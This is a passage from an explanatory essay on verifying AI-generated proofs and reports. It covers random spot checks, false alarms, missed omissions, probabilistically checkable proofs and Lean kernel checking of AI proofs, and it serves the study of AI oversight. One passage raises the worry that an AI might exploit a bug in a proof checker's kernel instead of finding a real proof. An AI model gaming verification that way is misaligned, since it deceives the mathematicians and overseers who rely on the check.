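Liu describes reviews that missed an error in an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that the mathematician Kamnitzer posed in 2022. OSVerify found a major error in the first draft. After the repair, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. This is a single case, known only because a later review succeeded, and Liu is an author of both the proof and the OSVerify paper.

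Nie and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition directly. They had one model, gpt-oss-120b, judge whole proofs many times and rejected a proof if enough votes went against it. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Going from 16 votes to 64 lowered the share of invalid proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% for university contest problems and left it at 35.6% for research problems. The extra votes gave a more precise estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they didn't make the model better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

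Repetition looks more useful in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). The researchers had an AI system answer 160 cardiology questions and check each claim in its answers against European clinical guidelines, and they ran the whole process three times. A clinical expert confirmed 59 distinct errors. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of them, depending on how the system retrieved passages from the guidelines, and the three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. If each run missed errors independently of the others, the three together would be expected to catch 73% to 80%, which is almost the same as the observed range.

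However, the system wrote new answers for each run, so a run could miss an error because its answer didn't contain that error. The 59 errors also exclude any that every run missed, so the true figures for three runs are probably lower.

It is better to use a second reader who makes different mistakes. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists misjudged 39.2% of the test claims and the first AI system they worked with misjudged 27.3%. If those mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on 10.7% of the claims. The actual figure was 11.2%, so the specialists and the AI made nearly independent mistakes. (This counts mistakes on true claims as well as false ones.)

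When the AI disagreed with a specialist, the specialist looked at the AI's reasons and decided again. This raised the specialists' accuracy from 60.8% to 80.4%, and two more rounds with stronger AI systems raised it to 90.9%. But in the first round, the specialists corrected none of the claims that both they and the AI had misjudged, because a claim went back to a specialist only if the AI disagreed.

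### False alarms

Suppose a reader wrongly marks one correct segment in a thousand. In a correct output of 400 segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%. For a sample of 40 segments, it is 3.9%. To keep the chance below 5% for a full reading, the reader must wrongly mark no more than about one segment in 7,800.

False alarms matter more in a search for a rare error, because nearly everything the reader sees is sound. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs from the previous section, 700 are sound and 300 have one error. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment checks 40 segments of each output. They raise an alarm on about 27 sound outputs and 29 flawed ones, but find the real error in only 18. So the reviewer finds a real error in fewer than a third of the outputs where they raise an alarm.

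Repeated reading makes this worse if a single objection is enough to reject the output. If the readings are independent, four full readings would find a lone error 97% of the time but would also reject 80% of sound outputs. Nie and colleagues tried this rule with 16 AI votes per proof. With either model they used, it rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs for both the contest problems and the research problems.

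The usual solution is to check each alarm again before acting on it. This takes little time, unlike rereading segments that someone has passed, because there are few alarms. In OSVerify, for example, one AI agent repeatedly splits the proof into smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each part and in the whole. A second agent then judges whether each suspected error is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. Nie and colleagues repeat that judgement 16 times and reject the proof if any one suspected error gets enough votes for "serious".

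The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when Nie and colleagues allowed it to reject at most 5% of valid ones. All figures are for gpt-oss-120b, a weak model they chose to imitate cases where the problem is too hard for the checker to solve.

| Proofs checked | Invalid / valid | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
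| Putnam100 (university contest) | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiads) | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With no false rejections allowed, the trained version still rejected 85.8%, 82.4% and 57.8%. The best result on Hard2Verify came from combining OSVerify with a checker that examines a proof in self-contained blocks. Together they rejected 94.4% of the invalid solutions at the 5% limit.

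These rates are for whole proofs, so they can't be used as *s* for a single segment. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the result, which inflates the measured performance. When they set the threshold using 100 other valid proofs instead, the untrained version still worked reasonably well, rejecting 45 of the 58 invalid contest proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. On research problems, even the trained version accepted more than a third of the invalid proofs.

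In the cardiology study, only 45% to 51% of the claims the checker flagged were real errors. I estimate from the audit that it wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the sound claims.

At that rate, a sample of 40 sound claims would produce at least one false alarm about half the time. The checker also missed errors. A clinical expert reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the 100, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, compared with 284 real errors among the flagged claims. That implies a sensitivity of about 39%, with an uncertainty range of 23% to 75%.

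False alarms can also introduce errors. The system rewrote the claims it flagged, and it made some correct claims wrong. Of the 49 genuine errors left among the flagged claims in the final answers, 17 came from these rewrites.

Both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate depend on what the reader counts as an error. In *One note in three*, a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had one model judge the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. Under a strict instruction to dismiss any suspicion it could defensibly refute, the model upheld 9.3%. Under a lenient instruction, it upheld 79.0%. A reviewer who reports a sensitivity therefore has to say what standard they applied.

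### Errors spread over several segments

So far, each error has been visible in one segment. But in the earlier example of a symbol that changes meaning between steps 12 and 310, the reader has to see both steps. A random sample of 40 segments includes both with probability

(40/400) × (39/399) = 0.98%.

The 400 segments form 79,800 pairs, and a sample of 40 contains only 780 of them, or about 1%. If the reader has to compare three segments to see the error, the chance that the sample contains all three falls to 0.09%. These figures are roughly *f*² and *f*³, where *f* is the fraction of segments sampled. Multiplying either one by the reader's sensitivity gives the chance of catching the error.

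The reader has to check 283 segments for an even chance of including both halves of a contradiction. A 95% chance requires checking 390, compared with 380 for an error in a single segment.

If a reader could have recognised the Manin constant error in any of the three places it affected, a 10% sample would have had a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

The best remedy is to follow references. If the reader looks up every definition and earlier result that a sampled segment uses, drawing step 310 is enough to find the contradiction with step 12, so the chance of catching it rises to 10%. If they can also search forwards from a definition to all its later uses, drawing either step is enough, and the chance is 19%. Each segment then takes longer to check, so the reader can check fewer of them.

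Reading consecutive segments helps when the segments that contradict each other are close together. If the reader picks one of ten blocks of 40 segments at random, the chance of seeing both of two contradictory neighbouring segments is 9.8% on average, ten times the chance with 40 segments drawn individually. For these errors, reading a single block is better, contrary to the earlier advice.

### Steps that depend on an earlier error

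Suppose step 200 of a proof is wrong and steps 201 to 205 follow correctly from it. If the reader checks only whether each step follows from the ones before it, only step 200 will fail.

Pandit and colleagues nevertheless had their graders mark any step derived from a mistake as wrong. This is sensible for an exam, which measures how much of the solution the student has established, but someone who uses such labels to plan a random check will overestimate *K*. In this example the labels give *K* = 6 and a 47% chance that a sample of 40 segments includes a bad one, but the chance of opening the one step that fails a local check is still 10%.

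We therefore can't tell from the 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify how many separate errors a flawed solution contains. To find out, we would need to count only the steps that would be wrong even if everything before them were right.

A reader can sometimes find that a derived step is false by testing its claim instead of checking how it follows from earlier steps. If step 203 gives a formula for all whole numbers, trying it with 1, 2 and 3 may show that it is false, and the reader can then trace the mistake back to step 200. In that case the derived step does count towards *K*. This doesn't work if the derived statement happens to be true or is too abstract to test.

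### Omissions

If a proof omits a case, that case isn't in any segment, so no sample of segments can include it. A reader can check all 400 segments perfectly, find each one correct, and still accept a proof that leaves out half of what it had to show.

The main argument in the Manin constant proof shows that the constant, ignoring its sign, divides 2, so it is 1 or 2. Chi and colleagues need a separate, more difficult argument to rule out 2. That second argument would be easy to leave out, and without it every remaining step would still be correct, but the conjecture would not be proved.

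Experienced graders do miss gaps in proofs. One of the five Hard2Verify solutions that the graders wrongly passed had to establish an exact value but omitted the proof of the upper bound, which takes more than a page in the official solution.

AI readers are especially likely to miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of having an AI model score pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note left out a fact that the consultation had established, and in 202, it had a fact added or altered. The model scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Doctors don't seem to share this weakness, since they caught omissions about as often as other errors in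 an earlier study that the paper cites.

To find sales omitted from a company's accounts, auditors have a standard method: they pick delivery records and look for each one in the accounts. Picking entries from the accounts and looking for the matching delivery records tests whether the recorded sales are real, but it cannot reveal a sale that is missing from the accounts.

A reviewer can also check the output against a list of what it should contain, such as the cases a theorem covers for a proof, the trials in a public register for a survey of drug research, or the requirements the customer agreed to for a program. If the list has *M* items and the output omits one, checking *m* items at random finds the gap with probability *s* × *m*/*M*, regardless of the output's length. With a list of 50 items, a reader who never misses a gap (*s* = 1) and checks 20 items has a 40% chance of finding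 it. It is often practical to check the whole list.

Fox and colleagues found that it also helps an AI reader to list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Another detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both did badly when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere.

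The list has to come from somewhere other than the output, or it will have the same gaps. It also has to be complete. Fox and colleagues tested their method of extracting facts on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Listing everything that a new proof needs is much harder, because working out which cases exist can be a large part of the problem.

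## Can an output be rewritten so that a small random sample is enough?

An output can be rewritten this way if it is a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step. The author can rewrite such a proof so that any error makes a large share of the possible spot checks fail. A few random spot checks will then probably expose the error, however long the proof is. The *n*/*N* limit doesn't apply to the rewritten proof, because it holds only when an error in one segment leaves the others unchanged.

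Most reviewers will have little use for the method because it doesn't work for ordinary prose, and a computer can usually check a whole formal proof, as several computers did in November 2026 with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Spreading one change over thousands of values

Simple repetition doesn't help. If one of 400 segments is bad and the author writes each segment ten times, ten of the 4,000 segments are bad. A random sample of 40 has a 9.6% chance of including a bad one, no better than before. Repeating only the wrong line would help, but Arora points out in *How NP Got a New Definition* that the author could hand over a version without the copies.

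Polynomials spread a change much further. The simplest example is a straight line, which is determined by two numbers. To encode the numbers 3 and 5, we put them at positions 1 and 2, draw the line through them, and read off its height at positions 1 to 6, which gives 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. If the second number is 6 instead of 5, we get 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, so every value except the first changes.

For a document of 400 symbols, we treat each symbol as a number and find the polynomial of degree below 400 that takes those values at positions 1 to 400. There is exactly one. We then write down its values at positions 1 to 4,000. (To keep the numbers small, we can replace each one by its remainder after division by a prime, such as 4,001.)

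Now suppose someone changes one symbol and encodes the document again. The difference between the old and new polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree below 400, so it is zero at no more than 399 positions. The two encodings already agree at the 399 unchanged symbols, so they must differ at all the other 3,601 positions. Changing several symbols also alters at least 3,601 values.

Two people can use this encoding to check whether their copies of a document match. If the copies differ in one symbol, comparing three random symbols detects the difference 0.75% of the time, while comparing three random values from the encoded copies detects it 99.9% of the time.

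The encoding also lets a computer recover the original even if 1,800 of the 4,000 values are wrong, because only one polynomial of degree below 400 matches at least 2,200 of the values in the table. Engineers call an encoding with this property an *error-correcting code*.

The encoding makes it easy to tell two documents apart, but it doesn't show whether either one is correct. A reviewer checking a proof has no correct version to compare it with. If the proof has a wrong step, its encoding is still a regular table of values, and a sample of it looks normal.

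### How a proof becomes checkable at random

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, makes a small random sample enough by encoding the results of the checks along with the proof. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in this form, so that the number of places the checker reads grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms grow very slowly. As they note, even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is below 300.

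Their method starts by turning the proof into a colouring puzzle. A computer that checks a formal proof performs a long series of small operations, and we can record each one as a colour at a point of a fixed network. The record is valid if every pair of neighbouring points has a permitted combination of colours. A wrong step in the proof leads to at least one forbidden pair. A small random check would still almost certainly miss the error, because there may be only one forbidden pair among millions.

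Next, the author encodes the colours as a polynomial. Babai and colleagues use several variables so that the checker can read fewer values. With 400 symbols and only one variable, the checker would have to read 401 values to detect an inconsistency, because any 400 values fit some polynomial of degree below 400. With two variables, we could arrange the symbols in a 20 by 20 square and extend it to a much larger square with a polynomial of degree at most 19 in each variable. Along any straight line through the larger square, the values follow a one-variable polynomial of degree at most 38, so 39 values determine the rest of the line and the checker can test a 40th against them.

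Arora describes a version in which the author also supplies a table listing a polynomial for every line. The checker reads one entry from that table and compares it with the main table's value at one point on that line. If the main table differs from every low-degree polynomial in at least a tenth of its values, it fails this test at least 5% of the time. A table that usually passes is therefore close to a single polynomial, and the checker can treat it as encoding one colouring.

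The checker still has to find out whether that colouring is valid. For each pair of neighbours, the method defines a number that is zero if the pair is permitted and nonzero otherwise. Even one forbidden pair makes the sum of the squares of these numbers nonzero, so the checker has to confirm that the sum is zero without adding up all the terms.

For example, the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *x* + 2*y* + *xy* has the values 1, 2, 3 and 5 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and these add up to 11. Suppose the author claims the sum is 12.

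1. The checker asks for a formula for *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1). The correct one is 4 + 3*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support the false total, the author has to give a different one, such as 4 + 4*x*, whose values add up to 12.
2. The checker picks a random *x* from 1 to 100. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value. At *x* = 7 it gives 32 instead of 25.
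3. The author now has to defend the claim that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 32, and so has to give a false formula for *f*(7, *y*) as well. The correct one is 8 + 9*y*.
4. The checker picks a random *y* from 1 to 100, calculates *f*(7, *y*) directly, and compares.

The false total goes undetected only if one of the two random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one, and the chance of that is at most 2%. In general, with *m* variables, degree *d* in each, and |*I*| numbers to choose from, the chance is at most *dm*/|*I*|.

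The author of a written proof must fill in its tables before the checker picks any random numbers, so the tables must contain the answers for every number the checker might pick. This prevents the author from tailoring each answer to the earlier ones, as someone answering questions one at a time could. Babai and colleagues also allow a computer program to supply the answers, but the checker then sends one of its questions, chosen at random, to a second copy of the program that hasn't received the others. If the two answers differ, the checker rejects the proof.

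A final round of encoding spreads any remaining error, so that if the tables are wrong in even one bit, the encoded version differs from every correct proof in more than 10% of its places.

### Why a constant number of readings is enough

A year later, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy removed even the slow growth with length by proving the *PCP theorem*. The full version of their paper, *Proof verification and the hardness of approximation problems* (1998), shows that the checker can read a constant number of bits, whatever the length of the proof. A true statement has a proof that always passes, and the checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement with probability at least one half.

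*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) gives a more visual proof of the same result. It starts from a list of tests like the colouring rules above, each of which compares two symbols. If the statement is false, at least one test fails whatever symbols the author writes, but in a list of 400 tests, it could be only one.

Dinur transforms the list so that the smallest possible share of failed tests doubles, while the list grows by at most a constant factor. Each doubling takes three steps:

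1. Add connections to the network of symbols, so that short walks from any point spread out widely.
2. Replace each symbol by a larger one that also states the values of all the points a few steps away. Each new test compares the larger symbols at the two ends of a short walk. It fails if they disagree about a point they both cover, or if the values they state break one of the old rules. Many different walks pass near any one broken rule, so a larger share of the tests now fails.
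3. Replace each test on large symbols by several tests on small ones, with extra pieces of proof to support them, so that the symbols don't keep growing.

Repeating this raises the share of failed tests to a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the proof. If that constant were 8%, for example, five doublings would be enough to reach it from one in 400. The checker would then need nine random tests to have at least an even chance of finding a failed one.

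Someone writing a false proof in this format cannot confine the errors to one place. Symbols that satisfy one test cause others to fail, and the theorem guarantees that at least a minimum share of tests will fail however the symbols are filled in. Ordinary proofs have no such minimum, so a random sample can miss one wrong step among 399 correct ones.

Each round of random readings at least halves the chance that a false statement passes. After ten rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024, so the checker rejects a false statement at least 99.9% of the time. The table compares this with ordinary reading.

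| Rounds | Minimum chance of rejecting a false statement | Segments of an ordinary 400-segment output to read for the same chance of opening a lone error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 |
| 2 | 75% | 300 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 388 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 400 |

The rounds are independent because the checker uses its own random numbers to pick new positions each time. Every round therefore has the same chance of exposing an error, whereas human or AI reviewers who reread a proof may keep missing the same one.

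According to Arora, Johan Håstad later reduced the number of bits read per round to three, but his version has a small chance of rejecting a correct proof. A checker that reads 300 bits can reduce the chance of accepting an incorrect proof to 2^−100.

A pass shows, with high probability, that the statement has a formal proof, but not that the author's original proof was sound. An author whose published argument has a gap could still supply a valid PCP if they know another proof that is correct. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

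The statement must also be encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise, as Babai and colleagues point out, the author could submit a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker who reads only a few places would not notice the difference.

### Checking that stored data is still there

Companies that keep files on someone else's computers similarly want to know that the files are intact without downloading all of them. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed checking a random sample of the files' blocks.

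The file's owner calculates a short tag for each block and stores the tags with the file. Later, the owner names some random blocks, and the server has to combine those blocks and their tags into one short answer. The owner can check this answer with a small secret key, and the server can't produce a valid answer without the blocks.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version by Ateniese and colleagues, gives the example of a file of 10,000 blocks. If the server has lost 1% of them, checking 460 random blocks reveals the loss with a probability above 99%. This follows the rule from the section on sample sizes that a 99% chance takes about 4.6*N*/*K* draws. If only one block is missing, the same check finds it 4.6% of the time.

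Losing a single block can seriously harm some files, and changing a single bit can make an encrypted file unreadable. Ateniese and colleagues therefore combine the spot check with an error-correcting code. The owner can repair a small loss, and a loss too large to repair affects so many blocks that a random sample will almost certainly include one of them. With reasonable settings, this lowers the chance of a successful attack from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

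Suppose the owner uses the polynomial code to turn 400 blocks into 800, any 400 of which are enough to rebuild the file. A code used to replace missing pieces is called an *erasure code*. To make even one original block unrecoverable, someone has to withhold at least 401 of the 800. The chance that ten random requests all succeed is then less than one in a thousand. Blockchain engineers use this idea in *data availability sampling*, in which many computers each request a few random pieces of an encoded batch of transactions to check that nobody is withholding it.

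These methods test only whether the data is present, so a server that stores a report intact will pass every check even if the report contains a false claim. Encoding the report as a polynomial makes its contents harder to lose, but does not make a false claim easier to recognise.

### Why reviewers rarely use this method

A PCP needs a *formal proof*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Arora warns journal editors that the method can't handle proofs in English.

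Formalisation has become less of an obstacle in mathematics. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now use AI to formalise their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

The empirical claims in a research report can't be derived from axioms. Whether a drug trial in 2015 found lower blood pressure, for example, depends on what happened in the trial. A formal proof could confirm that a report's total follows from its table, but not that the numbers in the table are right.

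Even for a formal proof, the rewriting has to process the whole proof at least once, so a reviewer who did it could have checked every step in the same pass. The rewriting saves work only if the author does it and the checker has much less computing power than the author. Babai and colleagues imagined such a case, in which one reliable PC monitors many supercomputers with untrusted hardware and software.

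### Checking every step of the Riemann hypothesis

Arora's survey opens with a hypothetical mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, several thousand pages long, that would take colleagues years to verify. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody needed a PCP to check it.

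In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* has to accept every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the first day's checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and the kernel accepted every one. A separately written checker, nanoda, checked the entire proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Someone checking modules at random would have had to open 166,428 of them for a 95% chance of including a single bad one.

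Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so the same family of models helped produce and test the proof. But dozens of other people also compiled the code and got an identical file. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

If a checker program's kernel has a bug that lets a false step through, running the program again will give the same result. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked.

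One remedy is to use several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

Complete checking can require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof needs about 50 gigabytes with the fastest checker. Running these checks is still far less trouble than having people read millions of lines.

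### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at its head. People have to decide whether that statement means what the author claims.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is not equal to *c*^*n*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

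Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be true only because no such *n* exists. Every checker would accept its proof, but the proof would establish nothing about Fermat's problem.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. Its formal statement takes one line: every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The statement was in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before the proof existed, so Alpöge didn't choose the wording, and experts had already examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the proved theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib. A sceptical mathematician has to read only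 that line and the definitions it uses, not the 17 million lines of proof.

Other statements depend on far more code. When Xena's post appeared, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all the most complicated ones.

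This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because a spot check would probably miss a single wrong line among those 5,600. However, Xena argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's proof works. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. An error that added an extra group to the list might go undetected, if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on it.

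The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one of them, a paper on a problem in algebra open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it. (The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.)

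*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the formal statement, the theorem in a paper, and the achievement the paper's author advertises. Lean covers only the formal statement. People have to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper, then judge whether the theorem amounts to what the author advertises.

Both comparisons mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The theorem also concerned fluids pushed by an outside force, while the prize problem concerns fluids without one.

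Human comparison can go wrong too. One review in the Sienickis' audit reported an apparent error in a proof about quantum games. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed a probability of failure into a probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

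## When is a partial check worth its cost?

For a single output with at most one decisive error, a partial check is never better than both reading everything and reading nothing. It can be the best choice if flawed outputs usually have several errors. It can also be worthwhile when the same producer writes many outputs, because the checks may reveal that the producer is unreliable or make the producer more careful.

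### One output with one possible error

Let *q* now be the chance that an output contains one decisive error, *L* the loss if the reviewer accepts it with the error, and *c* the cost of checking a segment. If the reviewer reads *n* of the *N* segments at random, the expected cost is

*cn* + *qL*(1 − *n*/*N*).

Each extra segment the reviewer reads adds *c* to the cost of reading and takes *qL*/*N* off the expected loss from an error in an unread segment. These amounts are the same for every segment, so the total expected cost is a straight line in *n*, the number of segments read, and its lowest point is at one end. Reading everything minimizes the expected cost if *qL* is greater than *cN*, and reading nothing minimizes it if *qL* is smaller.

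Suppose the chance of an error is 30% and each of the 400 segments costs $20 to check, so a full reading costs $8,000. If accepting a flawed output costs $10,000, the expected loss without any check is $3,000, and the reviewer should read nothing. If accepting a flawed output costs $40,000, the expected loss is $12,000, and the reviewer should read everything. The best choice switches when accepting a flawed output costs about $26,700.

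| Segments read | Expected cost if *L* = $10,000 | Expected cost if *L* = $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| 40 | $3,500 | $11,600 |
| 200 | $5,500 | $10,000 |
| 400 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

These figures are for a reader who catches every error. With 60% sensitivity, a full reading prevents only $7,200 of the $12,000 loss, so it isn't worth its $8,000 cost.

A reviewer who finds the only error can stop reading, which saves some money. The reviewer skips the *k*th reading if the error was in one of the *k* − 1 segments before it, which has probability *q*(*k* − 1)/*N*. Adding these up, a plan to read *n* segments takes

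*n* − *qn*(*n* − 1)/(2*N*)

readings on average. For a full reading this is 340 instead of 400, at a cost of about $6,800. The expected cost is now a curve that bends downwards as *n* grows, so its lowest point is still at one end. The best choice remains all or nothing, but it switches at about $22,700 instead of $26,700.

If *L* is between those two figures, a reviewer who decides one segment at a time will wrongly skip the check. For example, if *L* is $24,000, the first segment has a 0.075% chance of containing the error, so checking it prevents $18 of expected loss and costs $20. But each clean segment raises the chance that the next one contains the error, and checking the last segment prevents about $26 of expected loss. A full reading prevents $7,200 of expected loss for $6,800.

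### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming popularized the same rule in manufacturing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory compares the share of incoming parts that are defective with *k*₁/*k*₂, where *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting a part and *k*₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the share is higher and none if it is lower. This is the reviewer's rule, with *q*/*N* as the share of bad segments, *c* as *k*₁ and *L* as *k*₂.

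In one of Deming's examples, a company tested every integrated circuit it put into its televisions. A test cost $0.30, a repair cost $30, and only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, far below the break-even share of 1%. With 60 circuits in each television, the company was wasting nearly $18 per set. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even share was 0.05% and the actual share was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

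The rule assumes that only one kind of part matters, that the factory has good replacements, that it tests every finished product, and that a product fails if and only if the part is bad. The final test therefore catches every bad part, and *k*₂ is only the cost of a repair. A proof or report usually has no such test, so an error that the reviewer misses may mislead people for years. This makes *L* much harder to estimate than *k*₂, and it may be far larger.

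The incoming parts must also come from a stable process. Papadakis, who analysed several manufacturing cases in 1985, calls this a critical assumption, because a batch made while the process was out of control may be much worse than average. SPC for Excel therefore advises factories that have stopped inspecting to keep sampling enough parts to confirm the process is still stable. A reviewer can rarely assume that the error rate is stable, since a new AI model or an unfamiliar type of problem can change it immediately.

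Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they no longer needed full inspection. In several of the cases Papadakis studied, this had not happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### Several errors

If a flawed output has *K* errors and any one of them causes the loss *L*, the expected cost is

*cn* + *qL* × C(*N* − *K*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*).

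Each extra segment now helps less than the one before, because it matters only if the reviewer has missed every error so far. With ten errors and a loss of $10,000, the first segment prevents $75 of expected loss, the 40th prevents $29 and the 55th prevents just under the $20 it costs to read. The reviewer should therefore read about 55 segments. The expected cost is then $1,771, compared with $3,000 for reading nothing and $8,000 for reading everything.

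| Errors in a flawed output | Best number to read if *L* = $10,000 | Expected cost | Best number to read if *L* = $40,000 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $3,000 | 400 | $8,000 |
| 2 | 0 | $3,000 | 266 | $6,660 |
| 5 | 58 | $2,525 | 158 | $4,117 |
| 10 | 54 | $1,771 | 103 | $2,647 |
| 20 | 40 | $1,145 | 64 | $1,614 |

At the lower loss, checking is worthwhile only if a flawed output has at least three errors. If it has many errors, the best sample size gets smaller again, because a few readings will probably be enough to find an error.

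The table assumes that the reviewer fixes the sample size in advance. A reviewer who stops at the first error spends less on reading flawed outputs, so it is worth being willing to check slightly more segments. With ten errors and a loss of $10,000, the best plan for this reviewer is to stop after about 65 clean segments.

In practice the reviewer doesn't know the number of errors, *K*. If an output has a 15% chance of containing one error and a 15% chance of containing ten, and the loss is $10,000, the best fixed sample is about 36 segments, at an expected cost of $2,663. Nearly all the benefit comes from catching the outputs with ten errors.

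### Refusing, filtering or shortening the output

The reviewer may also be able to refuse an output unread. Suppose a sound output is worth *V* to the reviewer and a refused one is worth nothing. With one possible error, a partial check still can't be the best choice. If the reviewer would refuse the output even after a clean sample, there is no point in reading any of it. If the reviewer would accept it after a clean sample, the straight-line argument applies again.

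When *L* is $40,000 and *V* is $20,000, reading everything has an expected gain of $6,000, and accepting the output unread has an expected gain of $2,000. When *V* is only $10,000, both choices lose money on average, so the reviewer should refuse the output. Finding no errors in a 10% sample wouldn't change this, because it raises the chance that the output is sound to only 72.2%, and Bańka and Chudziak's threshold for accepting an output, *L*/(*V* + *L*), is 80% in this case.

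A cheap automatic filter can save expert time before anyone starts reading. Nie and colleagues measure a filter by how many outputs an expert has to review for each valid one. If a share *p* of the outputs is valid, this number is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/(*p*(1 − *w*)),

where *r* is the share of invalid outputs the filter rejects and *w* is the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert without a filter reads ten proofs for each valid one. At the rates that Nie and colleagues measured on research problems, repeated AI voting would reduce this to about 7.1, and the trained version of OSVerify to about 4.6.

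A filter can also change whether the remaining outputs are worth reading. If 30% of outputs are flawed and OSVerify performs as it did on the research problems, only 14.5% of the outputs that pass are flawed. Paying $8,000 to read one of these in full is then worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $55,000.

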